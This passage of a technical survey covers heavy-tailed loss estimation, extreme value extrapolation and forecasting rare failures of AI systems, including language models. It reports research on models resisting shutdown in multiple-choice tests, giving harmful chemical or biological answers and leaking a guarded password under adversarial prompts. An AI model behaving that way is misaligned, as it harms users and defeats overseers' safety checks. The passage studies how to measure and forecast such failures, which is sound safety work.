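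The truncated mean is a simpler estimator with the same rate. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) uses it to choose among options with heavy-tailed rewards. The truncated mean replaces the t-th observation with zero if its absolute value exceeds (u·t/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)), where u is an upper bound on E[|X|^(1+ε)]. In the Pareto example, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, this threshold is about 21 for the 100th loss and about 560 for the 10,000th. The threshold has to rise with t because a fixed one would leave a bias that more data could not remove.

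Van Parys and Zwart object that these guarantees depend on knowing a bound such as u. An evaluator would have to estimate that bound from the same few extreme losses that make the mean hard to estimate.

### Capping and smoothing weighted data

In reweighted data, the extreme values are products of a weight w and a loss or reward R, and the weights often become heavy-tailed when the source and target are far apart. Most remedies change each product separately and then average the results. The table shows four of them applied to a reward of 1. The old rule takes the action with probability π₀, and the new rule always takes it, so π = 1. The weight of 194 comes from the one matching run in the earlier example of two agents on a 50-step task.

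| Method | Value used for one case | If w = 2 | If w = 194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | wR | 2 | 194 |
| Clipping, M = 20 | min(w, M)·R | 2 | 20 |
| Power mean, η = 0.05 | wR/(1 − η + ηw) | 1.9 | 18.2 |
| Exponential smoothing, β = 0.7 | (π/π₀^β)·R | 1.6 | 39.9 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, γ = 0.05 | (1/γ)·log(1 + γwR) | 1.9 | 47.4 |

*Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) proposed exponential smoothing because clipping discards information. Clipping makes any two weights above M equal, even if the old rule took one of the actions far more often than the other. However, exponential smoothing also shrinks ordinary weights noticeably.

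Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived logarithmic smoothing by looking for the tightest bound on a new rule's performance. The resulting estimator has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that its variance is always finite. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the variance is at most 1/(γn).

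Clipping a small share of the weights can make an infinite variance finite. In the earlier example where task difficulty has rate r = 0.6 in the target, the weighted loss has a tail index of 1.36. If the evaluator clips the weights at 5, the tail index rises to 3, the index of the loss itself, and the variance becomes finite. However, the clipped average converges to 1.92 instead of 2.25. About one source case in 200 has a weight above 5, and clipping these weights lowers the result by 15%.

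### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proposed an estimator that transforms the whole sample together:

LSE = (1/λ)·log((1/n) Σ e^(λwᵢRᵢ)), with λ < 0.

When wᵢRᵢ is very large, e^(λwᵢRᵢ) is close to zero, so increasing wᵢRᵢ further barely changes the estimate. With λ = −0.1 and 10,000 cases of ordinary size, adding one extreme case can raise the estimate by only about 0.001. As λ approaches zero, LSE approaches the plain weighted average.

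The theory assumes that rewards are non-negative and that E[(wR)^(1+ε)] is at most some finite ν for every rule under consideration, with ε between 0 and 1. Neither the rewards nor the weights need an upper limit. Suppose an evaluator uses LSE to pick the best of N rules. The regret is the true value of the best rule minus that of the rule picked. Write D = log(4N/δ). If n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

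|λ|^ε·ν/(1+ε) + C₁·D/(n|λ|) + C₂·√(ν·D·|λ|^(ε−1)/n),

where C₁ and C₂ stay bounded as λ approaches zero. The first term comes from bias and does not depend on n. The other two come from random error and grow as λ approaches zero, for any ε below 1. With λ = −n^(−1/(1+ε)), all three shrink as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is the best rate for estimating a mean under the same kind of assumption.

In one experiment, Behnamnia and colleagues drew actions x from normal distributions and set the reward to e^(1.4x²), so that weighted rewards had infinite variance. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 logged actions each. The mean squared error was 0.67 for LSE, 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing, 4.2 for exponential smoothing, and above 130 for both clipping and the power mean. LSE still underestimated the true value, about 5.9, by 0.6 on average.

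Clipping did badly because the largest rewards in this experiment had the smallest weights, so capping the weights did not change the extreme products of weight and reward, wR. This supports a point by Sakhi and colleagues, whose bound favours clipping the weight alone only if every reward is 0 or 1, and capping wR otherwise.

LSE had less of an advantage when rewards were bounded. Behnamnia and colleagues also trained classifiers of handwritten characters from logs in which a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. They compared seven methods in ten settings, some with misrecorded rewards or probabilities. LSE produced the most accurate classifier in five settings and was within 0.7 percentage points of the best in the other five.

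### A simulation in which two error measures disagree

Behnamnia and colleagues introduce LSE with a simulation that uses unweighted draws from a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 and mean 1. They set λ = −0.1 and compared LSE with the plain average in 10,000 samples at each of five sample sizes. LSE underestimated the mean by 0.158 with 10 draws and by 0.163 with 10,000. More data did not reduce this bias because λ stayed fixed. As the number of draws grows, LSE approaches −10·log E[e^(−X/10)], which is 0.835, so the underestimate approaches 0.165.

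The printed variance of 0.0268 for LSE at n = 10,000 is too large to be right. Since e^(−X/10) always lies between 0 and 0.967, its variance is at most 0.234, which limits the variance of LSE to about 0.003. The actual variance of e^(−X/10) is 0.0082, so the variance of LSE is about 0.0001 and its mean squared error is about 0.027, roughly half the printed 0.0534.

The printed mean squared error of the plain average, 0.84, is also misleading. The true value is infinite, and a simulation gives a finite one only because it has a finite number of draws. Most simulations of this size would give a value near 0.02, slightly lower than LSE's.

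The table shows the recomputed results for 10,000 draws. The typical error is the median distance between the estimate and the true mean.

| | Plain average | LSE, λ = −0.1 | LSE, λ = −0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 0 | 0.165 | 0.03 |
| Mean squared error | infinite | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Typical error | 0.036 | 0.165 | about 0.036 |

LSE with λ = −0.1 has a finite mean squared error, while the plain average's is infinite. But LSE's typical error is more than four times as large, and the plain average is closer to the true mean in about 97% of samples. The other 3% include the rare, enormous overestimates that make the plain average's mean squared error infinite. Lugosi and Mendelson warn that mean squared error can mislead in this way, and prefer to judge an estimator by the error it exceeds with only a given small probability. The right measure depends on how much harm a large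 error would do.

The last column uses λ = −n^(−1/(1+ε)), with ε close to 0.5. With this choice, LSE has about the same typical error as the plain average, without the enormous overestimates. LSE's poor results in the simulation are therefore due more to a poor choice of λ than to the method itself. But choosing λ well requires some knowledge of the tail index, which an evaluator usually has to estimate.

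### Corrupted data and genuine extremes

Limiting extreme values makes sense when they may be mistakes. If a logging fault records the probability of an action as 0.001 instead of 0.1, its weight is 100 times too large. A single false value can push the plain average arbitrarily high. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* also covers samples in which an adversary has replaced a fraction η of the values. With finite variance and a suitable j, the trimmed mean's error is at most a constant times σ√η + σ√(log(4/δ)/n). More data shrink only the second term. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) obtains the same optimal rates for the trimmed mean from a more general method that gives less weight to distant observations.

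The main objection to robust estimators is that an extreme loss may be real and may be what the evaluator most needs to know about. Shrinking it makes the system look safer than it is and can hide distribution shift. In the earlier example where the tail index falls to 1.2 only above the 99% quantile of 7.2, the true mean rises from 1.00 to 1.22, but if an evaluator caps every loss at 7.2, the capped mean is 0.86 both before and after the shift. LSE does better but still misses most of the increase from a larger shift. In the earlier example where the index of the whole distribution falls to 1.2, the mean rises by 78%, but LSE with λ = −0.1 rises by only 17%, from 0.83 to 0.98. Its bias is much larger after the shift, so comparing the two estimates does not cancel it out.

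Uehara (2026), in *SHIFT*, defends leaving out extreme events such as adverse drug reactions, market flash crashes and unusually big spenders when the aim is to estimate a stable "core" relationship, such as the usual response to a dose of a drug. Uehara treats these events as contamination of that core. But someone deciding whether a drug is safe needs an estimate that includes the adverse reactions. Uehara accepts that the tail may be part of the real response when extreme outcomes are associated with high doses, and suggests testing for this before relying on the robust estimate.

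It may not be possible to identify false extremes from the data alone. In Uehara's simulations, the method identified outliers with an F1 score of about 0.96 when they were clearly separated from the other data. When they came from a heavy-tailed distribution, many were of ordinary size, and the score was only about 0.7. Uehara considers this a limit for any method that ranks cases by how extreme they are. An evaluator may learn more by checking the records behind the largest losses, which are usually few.

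### When an underestimate is useful

The objection is weaker when the outcomes are rewards. A company that underestimates what a new rule will earn may miss an opportunity, but one that overestimates it may adopt a rule that does worse than expected. Van Parys and Zwart point out that the usual definitions of an optimal estimator treat both errors alike, while the decision maker mainly needs protection from overestimates.

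Logarithmic smoothing provides this protection for any non-negative reward with a finite mean, however heavy its tail. Let Z = wR be a weighted reward with mean V. Then E[1 + γZ] = 1 + γV ≤ e^(γV). If V̂ is the smoothed estimate from n independent cases, e^(γnV̂) is the product of the n values of 1 + γZ, so its mean is at most e^(γnV). By Markov's inequality,

Pr(V̂ > V + log(1/δ)/(γn)) ≤ δ.

With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate exceeds the true value by more than 0.006. The evaluator does not need to know the tail index or any moment of Z.

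No similar guarantee exists for a system's losses, where the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the mean. The earlier example of a failure in one case in 10,000 is just as easy to miss if the loss is 2 million instead of 2,000. Data alone therefore cannot put an upper limit on the mean of an unbounded loss, so the evaluator has to assume something about the part of the tail that was not observed in the test.

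Estimators that err towards low rewards can also favour a worse rule. Aouali and colleagues give an example with 100 possible actions, whose expected rewards fall evenly from 0.1 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. The old rule takes action 50 in 95% of cases and divides the rest equally among the others. If a new rule always takes one of those other actions, each matching log has a weight of 1,980. With 50,000 logs and weights clipped at 100, the expected estimate for always taking action 1 is about 0.005 instead of 0.1, while the estimate for always taking action 50 is close to its true value of 0.051. Clipping therefore favours always taking action 50, which is almost what the old rule does, even though action 1 has nearly twice the expected reward.

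More generally, an unbiased estimate is of little use if it needs far more data than anyone can collect to become accurate, and a stable estimate with some bias may then be the better guide. The results for LSE with λ = −0.002 support this, since it avoided the rare enormous errors and its typical error was no larger.

For losses, an evaluator can keep the stability without hiding the tail by splitting the mean at a threshold u:

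E[X] = E[min(X, u)] + E[max(X − u, 0)].

Ordinary data are enough to estimate the first term accurately. In the Pareto example with u = 7.2, when the index above u falls to 1.2, the first term stays at 0.86 while the second rises from 0.14 to 0.36. An evaluator who reports only the capped mean would miss this increase.

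## Extrapolating from the worst test results to deployment

When an evaluator splits a mean loss at a high threshold, the part above it depends on losses that few tests contain. An evaluator who cannot run a bigger test has to assume a shape for the tail, fit it to the largest losses in the test, and extrapolate to larger ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, narrows the choice of shapes.

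### The three limiting shapes

Take the largest of n independent losses, subtract a constant that depends on n, and divide by another. If the distribution of the result approaches a fixed shape as n grows, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem allows only three, and one formula covers them all:

H(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)),

which becomes exp(−e^(−z)) at ξ = 0. The shape parameter ξ depends on the tail of the original losses.

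| Limiting shape | ξ | Tail of the losses | Examples | Effect of ten times as many cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | above 0 | power law with tail index 1/ξ | Pareto | largest loss grows about 10^ξ-fold |
| Gumbel | 0 | falls faster than any power | exponential, normal, log-normal | for an exponential tail, largest loss rises by a fixed amount |
| Reversed Weibull | below 0 | ends at a finite maximum | uniform | gap to the maximum shrinks about 10^\|ξ\|-fold |

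The same parameter describes how far losses exceed a high threshold u. For power-law tails, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, restate the standard result that the excesses X − u approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

Pr(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale, and ξ is the parameter called k in Pareto smoothing. An evaluator chooses u, estimates ξ and β from the excesses, and multiplies this formula by the fraction of losses above u. The result is an estimated probability for any loss above u, including losses larger than any in the test.

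For the Pareto losses with index 1.5 and mean 1, the formula is exact. At u = 7.2, which 1% of losses exceed, ξ is 2/3 and β is 4.8. The average excess is β/(1 − ξ), or 14.4, which agrees with the earlier split at 7.2. The chance of a loss above 1,000 is about 6 in a million. Only 6% of tests with 10,000 cases contain such a loss, but a typical test of that size contains about 100 losses above u. The Hill estimator, a common choice for power-law tails, estimates ξ as the average of log(loss/u) over those losses. Its standard error here is about 0.067. If the estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, the estimated chance of a loss above 1,000 is 2.7 in a million, and if it is one standard error too high, the estimated chance is 12 in a million.

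### Assumptions that data cannot check

The theory describes the distribution of excesses in the limit of high thresholds, so a fit at any real threshold is an approximation. A low threshold may include losses that do not follow the limiting shape, while a high one leaves too few excesses to fit. Evaluators can partly check their choice by raising the threshold and seeing whether the estimate of ξ changes.

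No such check can show how losses are distributed above the largest one in the test. Suppose three systems' losses follow the same Pareto distribution, with an index of 1.5, up to 718, a level that one case in 100,000 reaches. Above that level, the first system's losses keep the same index and the third's have an index of 1, while the second system never loses more than 718. Their mean losses are 1, infinity and 0.99 for the first, third and second systems respectively. About 99% of tests with 1,000 cases contain no loss as large as 718, and those tests cannot distinguish the three systems. An evaluator can calculate the worst case over tails close to the fitted one, but must choose how much the tails may differ from it.

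The basic theory also assumes that cases are independent and come from one distribution. Extreme losses often share a cause, such as a single software fault. When they do, a hundred of them may provide little more information than one.

### How few samples suffice when the tail model holds

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in K cases, to within 10% and with 95% confidence. Doing this by counting how often the event happens takes about 480·K samples, according to Ahn and colleagues. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 480 million samples.

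If the losses are known to follow a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, far fewer are enough. Let η be the acceptable relative error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For large K, Ahn and colleagues prove that about

2·log(2/δ)·log²(K)/log²(1 + η)

samples suffice. For the one-in-a-million event, this comes to about 155,000. The saving is possible because every case helps to estimate the tail index a, including the ordinary ones. Since Pr(X > x) = (m/x)^a, the logarithm of the probability is proportional to a, and an error of 1% in a changes a one-in-a-million probability by about 14%. To keep the final error below 10%, the evaluator needs a to within about 0.7%. That tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/log K, and the error in a shrinks as 1/√n, so the required n grows only as log²(K). The same rate holds for exponential losses and for normal losses with unknown mean and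 variance.

Ahn and colleagues' main conclusion is nevertheless a warning. They also fitted generalised Pareto distributions, using a version of the Hill estimator for ξ and the median of means to help estimate β. Even when the data followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, this method needed more samples than plain counting for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. They then tried a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, whose tail is a power law multiplied by a slowly varying function. Even with over a billion samples, their estimate of a probability of about one in a million was off by more than 10% for a wide range of thresholds.

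The first of these failures seems to come from the choice of estimator. The Hill estimator assumes a pure power law, which a generalised Pareto distribution approaches only gradually. Maximum likelihood would need about half a million samples for their example with ξ = 0.5, according to the standard large-sample formula. The second failure is harder to avoid because the fitted shape is wrong at any finite threshold, and a wrong shape can greatly change the estimated tail probability. Ahn and colleagues describe a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2 for which a fitted normal distribution gives a chance of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a fitted generalised Pareto distribution gives a chance about 1,000 times higher.

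Accuracy to within 10% is a strict standard, though. Many safety decisions need only the right order of magnitude, and the earlier estimates from 100 excesses were within a factor of about two. The confidence level may matter more for these decisions. If an estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong by any amount, a cautious evaluator cannot treat the event as much rarer than 5%. Ahn and colleagues suggest making δ, the chance of such an error, about as small as the event's probability. For a one-in-a-million event, this takes only about four times as many samples as δ = 5%.

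### Elicitation probabilities

If a test records only whether a system failed, and no case failed, there is nothing to extrapolate from. Developers of language models often face this problem, since they may test a few thousand queries before a release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures how close each query came to causing a failure.

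A language model's outputs are partly random, so a query that usually leads to a refusal may occasionally lead to a harmful answer. The elicitation probability p of a query is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, evaluators can compute p directly from the model's output probabilities. Otherwise, they can sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour, although a very small p is hard to estimate this way.

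Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A p of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, 0.1 gives −0.83 and 0.9 gives 2.25. The score can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so extrapolating it never produces a probability above 1. They then assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which belongs to the Gumbel case:

log Pr(ψ > s) ≈ b − g·s for large s, with g > 0.

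To fit this line, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of exceeding the i-th highest of m test scores as i/(m + 1), then use least squares on the ten highest scores to find b and g. The score that one query in n exceeds is (log n + b)/g, and reversing the transform converts that score back into a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

They expect the Gumbel case by analogy with language model training, where the average of −log p for the correct text falls roughly as a power of the amount of training. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of n, which is equivalent to the straight line above. The analogy makes the line plausible but does not prove it, and the main evidence for the method is its results.

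### Three forecasts and a worked example

Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are 2%, 1.4%, 1%, 0.8%, 0.7%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.45%, 0.4% and 0.35%. Their scores fall from −1.36 to −1.73, and their estimated exceedance probabilities rise from 1/1,000 to 10/1,000. Least squares gives g = 6.18 and b = −15.26.

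| Deployment queries | Forecast score | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.98 | 7% |
| 100,000 | −0.61 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.23 | 28% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. A threshold of 10% corresponds to a score of −0.83, and about one query in 24,000 exceeds that score. For a threshold of 50%, the forecast is about one query in 41 million.

Aggregate risk is much higher than the 7% forecast for the worst single query. The ten probabilities add up to 0.082, so 10,000 similar queries would produce at least 0.82 failures on average, and the chance of at least one failure would be above 55%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

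The line is fitted to only ten scores, so it is sensitive to each of them. If the highest probability in the test had been 4% instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 31% instead of 16%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers computed the probability p that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer to each query. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test set, which assumes that −log p is log-normal.

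| Mean absolute error, in orders of magnitude | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. Still, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If the 72% and the mean error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This matters because a low forecast makes a system seem safer than it is.

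More data improved the Gumbel-tail method but barely helped the log-normal method, which became worse at estimating behaviour frequency as test sets grew. The log-normal fit relies on typical queries, and describing those more precisely does not correct its tail. A moderate error in the height of the tail also produces an enormous error in the estimate of how often queries cross a fixed threshold.

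Predicting one exact sentence is an artificial task, so Jones and colleagues also sampled full answers from one model and checked them for a key term. They kept only the cases where no query in the early test had an elicitation probability of 50% or more. The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

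In a less adversarial experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers averaged answers over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

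These tests covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line by six orders of magnitude, and nobody can easily check the result in advance. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it, but they tested neither case.

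### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why these forecasts go wrong. Let M be the number of test inputs and N the number of deployment inputs. Let q(y) be the score that one input in e^y exceeds, and q′ its slope at y = log M, the edge of the test data. They prove that

forecast − highest deployment score = T + C − G + remainder.

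T is noise that arises because the highest scores in the test and in deployment are partly a matter of luck. It is proportional to q′ but otherwise has the same distribution for every model. Its average is usually above zero, because the rule i/(m + 1) tends to treat the highest test scores as less rare than they are, which makes the line climb too fast. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average is about 1.5·q′. In the worked example, correcting for this would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 16% to roughly 10%. This bias may also explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. Other rules for assigning exceedance probabilities remove the bias but not the randomness. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, for a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, no other forecasting method could reduce the mean square of the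 noise by more than about half if its forecast uses only the ten highest scores and shifts and scales with them.

The term C comes from curvature. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the true scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low; if it is lighter, the forecast is too high. In large tests, C becomes small relative to the noise for normal and log-normal scores, but not for Pareto scores, where the remainder also stays large.

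Anyone applying the method to heavy-tailed losses should therefore take logarithms of the losses first. In the Pareto example, one loss in 100 exceeds 7.2 and one in 1,000 exceeds 33. A straight line through these two points puts the one-in-100,000 loss at 86, but the true value is 718. The logarithm of a Pareto loss has an exactly exponential tail, so a line through the logarithms of the same two points gives 718. An elicitation probability needs no such adjustment because it cannot exceed 1, but for the same reason it does not measure how much harm a failure would do.

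G is the gap that opens when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input and the test does not. If this kind makes up a fraction f of all inputs, the chance of that happening is

(1 − f)^M·(1 − (1 − f)^N).

If one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 inputs will include none of that kind and a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. Fitting a better curve to the test results can't correct for this, because scores on ordinary inputs may carry no information about the rare ones.

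### Forecasts on real user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

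The forecasts can err in either direction, however. In another experiment with offensive first words, the deployment was always ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low by 2.5·q′ with 1,000 test prompts, but too high by 0.35·q′ with 5,000 and by 3.4·q′ with 25,000. Forecasts for response length and for a toxicity rating were too high on average at all three sizes, probably because those scores come close to an upper limit that the line ignores. Adding a standard safety margin therefore cannot fix the method, and a larger test does not always make the forecast more accurate.

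### When test and deployment inputs differ

If test and deployment inputs come from different distributions, the error also includes the gap between the two tails at the level that one input in N exceeds. Schwarzer and Niekum show in an appendix that ordinary measures of distance between distributions can miss this gap entirely.

They let the test scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and add a small group of dangerous inputs to the deployment. In a deployment of one million inputs, for example, this group might make up two inputs per million, all with scores above 23.8. The score that one input in a million exceeds is then 13.8 in the test distribution and at least 23.8 in deployment, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.00003. Larger deployments can make the divergence arbitrarily small without closing the gap between the two scores. A KL divergence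 near zero therefore offers almost no reassurance about forecasts of the worst case, although it was a hopeful sign, if not a guarantee, for importance weighting.

A bound on the tail itself is more useful. Suppose deployment inputs exceed any given high score at most ρ times as often as test inputs do. The developer can then forecast as if the deployment were ρ times as large. With ρ = 10 in the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries rises from 16% to 28%. The developer has to base the bound on knowledge of how people will use the system, because neither set of scores includes values high enough to confirm it.

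Distribution shift made forecasts much less accurate in an experiment called the password game, which measured the chance that each prompt would make a small language model reveal a password it had been told to keep secret. When test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast's mean squared error was 3.1 squared orders of magnitude. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment only the other kinds, the error rose to 13.8, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

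### Training a model to be forecastable

Since a better forecasting method cannot recover information that the test lacks, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. Their forecastability training repeatedly divides a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to the test set and then adjusts the model to reduce

Σⱼ wⱼ·(forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²,

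where j runs over the highest deployment scores and wⱼ are weights. The model thus learns to behave in such a way that its worst scores continue the line through its ordinary high scores.

A model could also achieve this by becoming uniformly dangerous. In an early trial without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise an input's score.

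In the password game, forecastability training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, averaged over ten training runs. The mean squared error fell from 3.1 to 0.07, so the typical error fell from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about 2. Training the model directly to keep the password secret improved the forecast less than 6-fold, although it lowered the highest leak probability by about as much as forecastability training did. In the second main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. Forecastability training did better only after a statistical correction to each forecast, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training. The grid experiment is therefore weaker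 evidence that forecastability training has a benefit beyond that of making a system safer in the usual way.

The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts broke the models, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version, which limits how far training can move the scores, kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error 3.2-fold. The forecast improved in 33 of 40 groups of new prompts. The 3.2-fold reduction is the more realistic figure for natural prompts, and it means the typical error fell by less than half.

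Some gains went beyond the exact quantity that training targeted. In a harder password game, forecasts from five other fitting methods also became much more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum checked whether the model had merely learned to reveal the password later in its reply, where the score would not detect it. The original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies, and the trained model in none.

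All of these tests used new examples of kinds that the training had included. So did the experiment with different test and deployment prompts, where training reduced the squared error 59-fold. The model had trained on the same division between mild test prompts and more dangerous deployment prompts, so only the forecast had to extrapolate from one to the other. The most dangerous prompts in the password game came from an automated search for weaknesses in the original model. The experiments do not show how the trained model would respond to a new search for its own weaknesses.

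Schwarzer and Niekum did not test unforeseen shifts. The training objective does not constrain how a model scores on a kind of input it never encountered. If a kind of input occurs once in ten million, it would probably be missing from a million training inputs but would appear about 100 times in a deployment of a billion inputs.

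## Measuring failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

Forecasting from the worst test results requires a measure of how close each case came to failing. Often there is no such measure, as when a test records only whether a car crashed. The simplest alternative is to count failures, and even a count of zero gives some information about the failure rate.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction θ of cases and an evaluator runs n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because −log 0.05 is about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures in 1,000 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. If the 1,000 cases are ten slight variations on each of 100 situations, they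 are not independent, and the bound may be closer to 3%.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20% requires roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

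Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025), writing for the driverless taxi company Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles of its driving up to January 2025. They reported that crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse happened 85% less often than in a benchmark for human drivers. That distance is too short to show much about deaths, because a fleet with the average human death rate would have a 54% chance of covering it without one. Evidence about one level of severity may not apply to another. If a fleet had 80% fewer crashes but each crash was six times as likely to kill someone, it would cause 20% more deaths.

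A new city brings distribution shift. Let p_k be the share of past miles of kind k, such as driving in snow, let q_k be the share in the new city, and let θ_k be the failure rate per mile. If each θ_k is the same in both places, a record of n miles without failure gives

Σ q_k·θ_k = Σ (q_k/p_k)·p_k·θ_k ≤ max(q_k/p_k)·3/n.

When conditions change, the upper bound on the failure rate grows by a factor equal to the largest importance weight, which is the largest ratio of a condition's new frequency to its old one. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles without a death, 1% of them in snow. The 95% upper bound is about 6 deaths per 100 million miles on the same mix of roads. In a city where 30% of miles are snowy, snow is 30 times as common, so the bound rises to 180. If the fleet had never driven in snow, its record would give no useful bound for that city.

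### Testing where failures are likely

Evaluators who can choose their test cases may draw from a distribution that fails more often and then reweight the results. This uses the same importance weights as before, except that the evaluator now chooses the source distribution P. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on case x and 0 otherwise. The estimator is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)]·F(xᵢ).

The ideal sampling distribution is p*(x) = q(x)·F(x)/θ, which contains only failures, in the same proportions as in actual use. Every draw then has weight θ, so a single draw would give the right answer. But the formula contains θ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, and sampling from p* requires knowing where all the failures are. If some failures are worse than others, the ideal density is proportional to q(x)·ℓ(x), where ℓ is the loss. Weight times loss is then the same for every draw, so even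 a heavy-tailed loss would cause no random error as long as its mean was finite.

In practice, evaluators have to guess where the failures are. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the risk-assurance company DNV describes its method for testing vehicles and drones. After each test, a statistical model updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. A fraction α of later tests concentrates on the suspected failure region, while the rest are drawn from normal operating conditions. The probability of testing a condition, p(x), is therefore never below (1 − α) times its probability in normal operation, q(x), so no weight q(x)/p(x) can exceed 1/(1 − α). In simulations of adaptive cruise control and drone flight, this method gave less variable estimates and tighter upper bounds than ordinary random tests.

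### A worked example with a missing failure type

Suppose a warehouse robot has two causes of failure, wet floors and a faulty sensor. The evaluator knows only about the wet floors, so runs half of the tests on wet floors and draws the other half from normal conditions.

| | Share of cases in use | Failure rate | Contribution to θ | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.00002 | about 50% |
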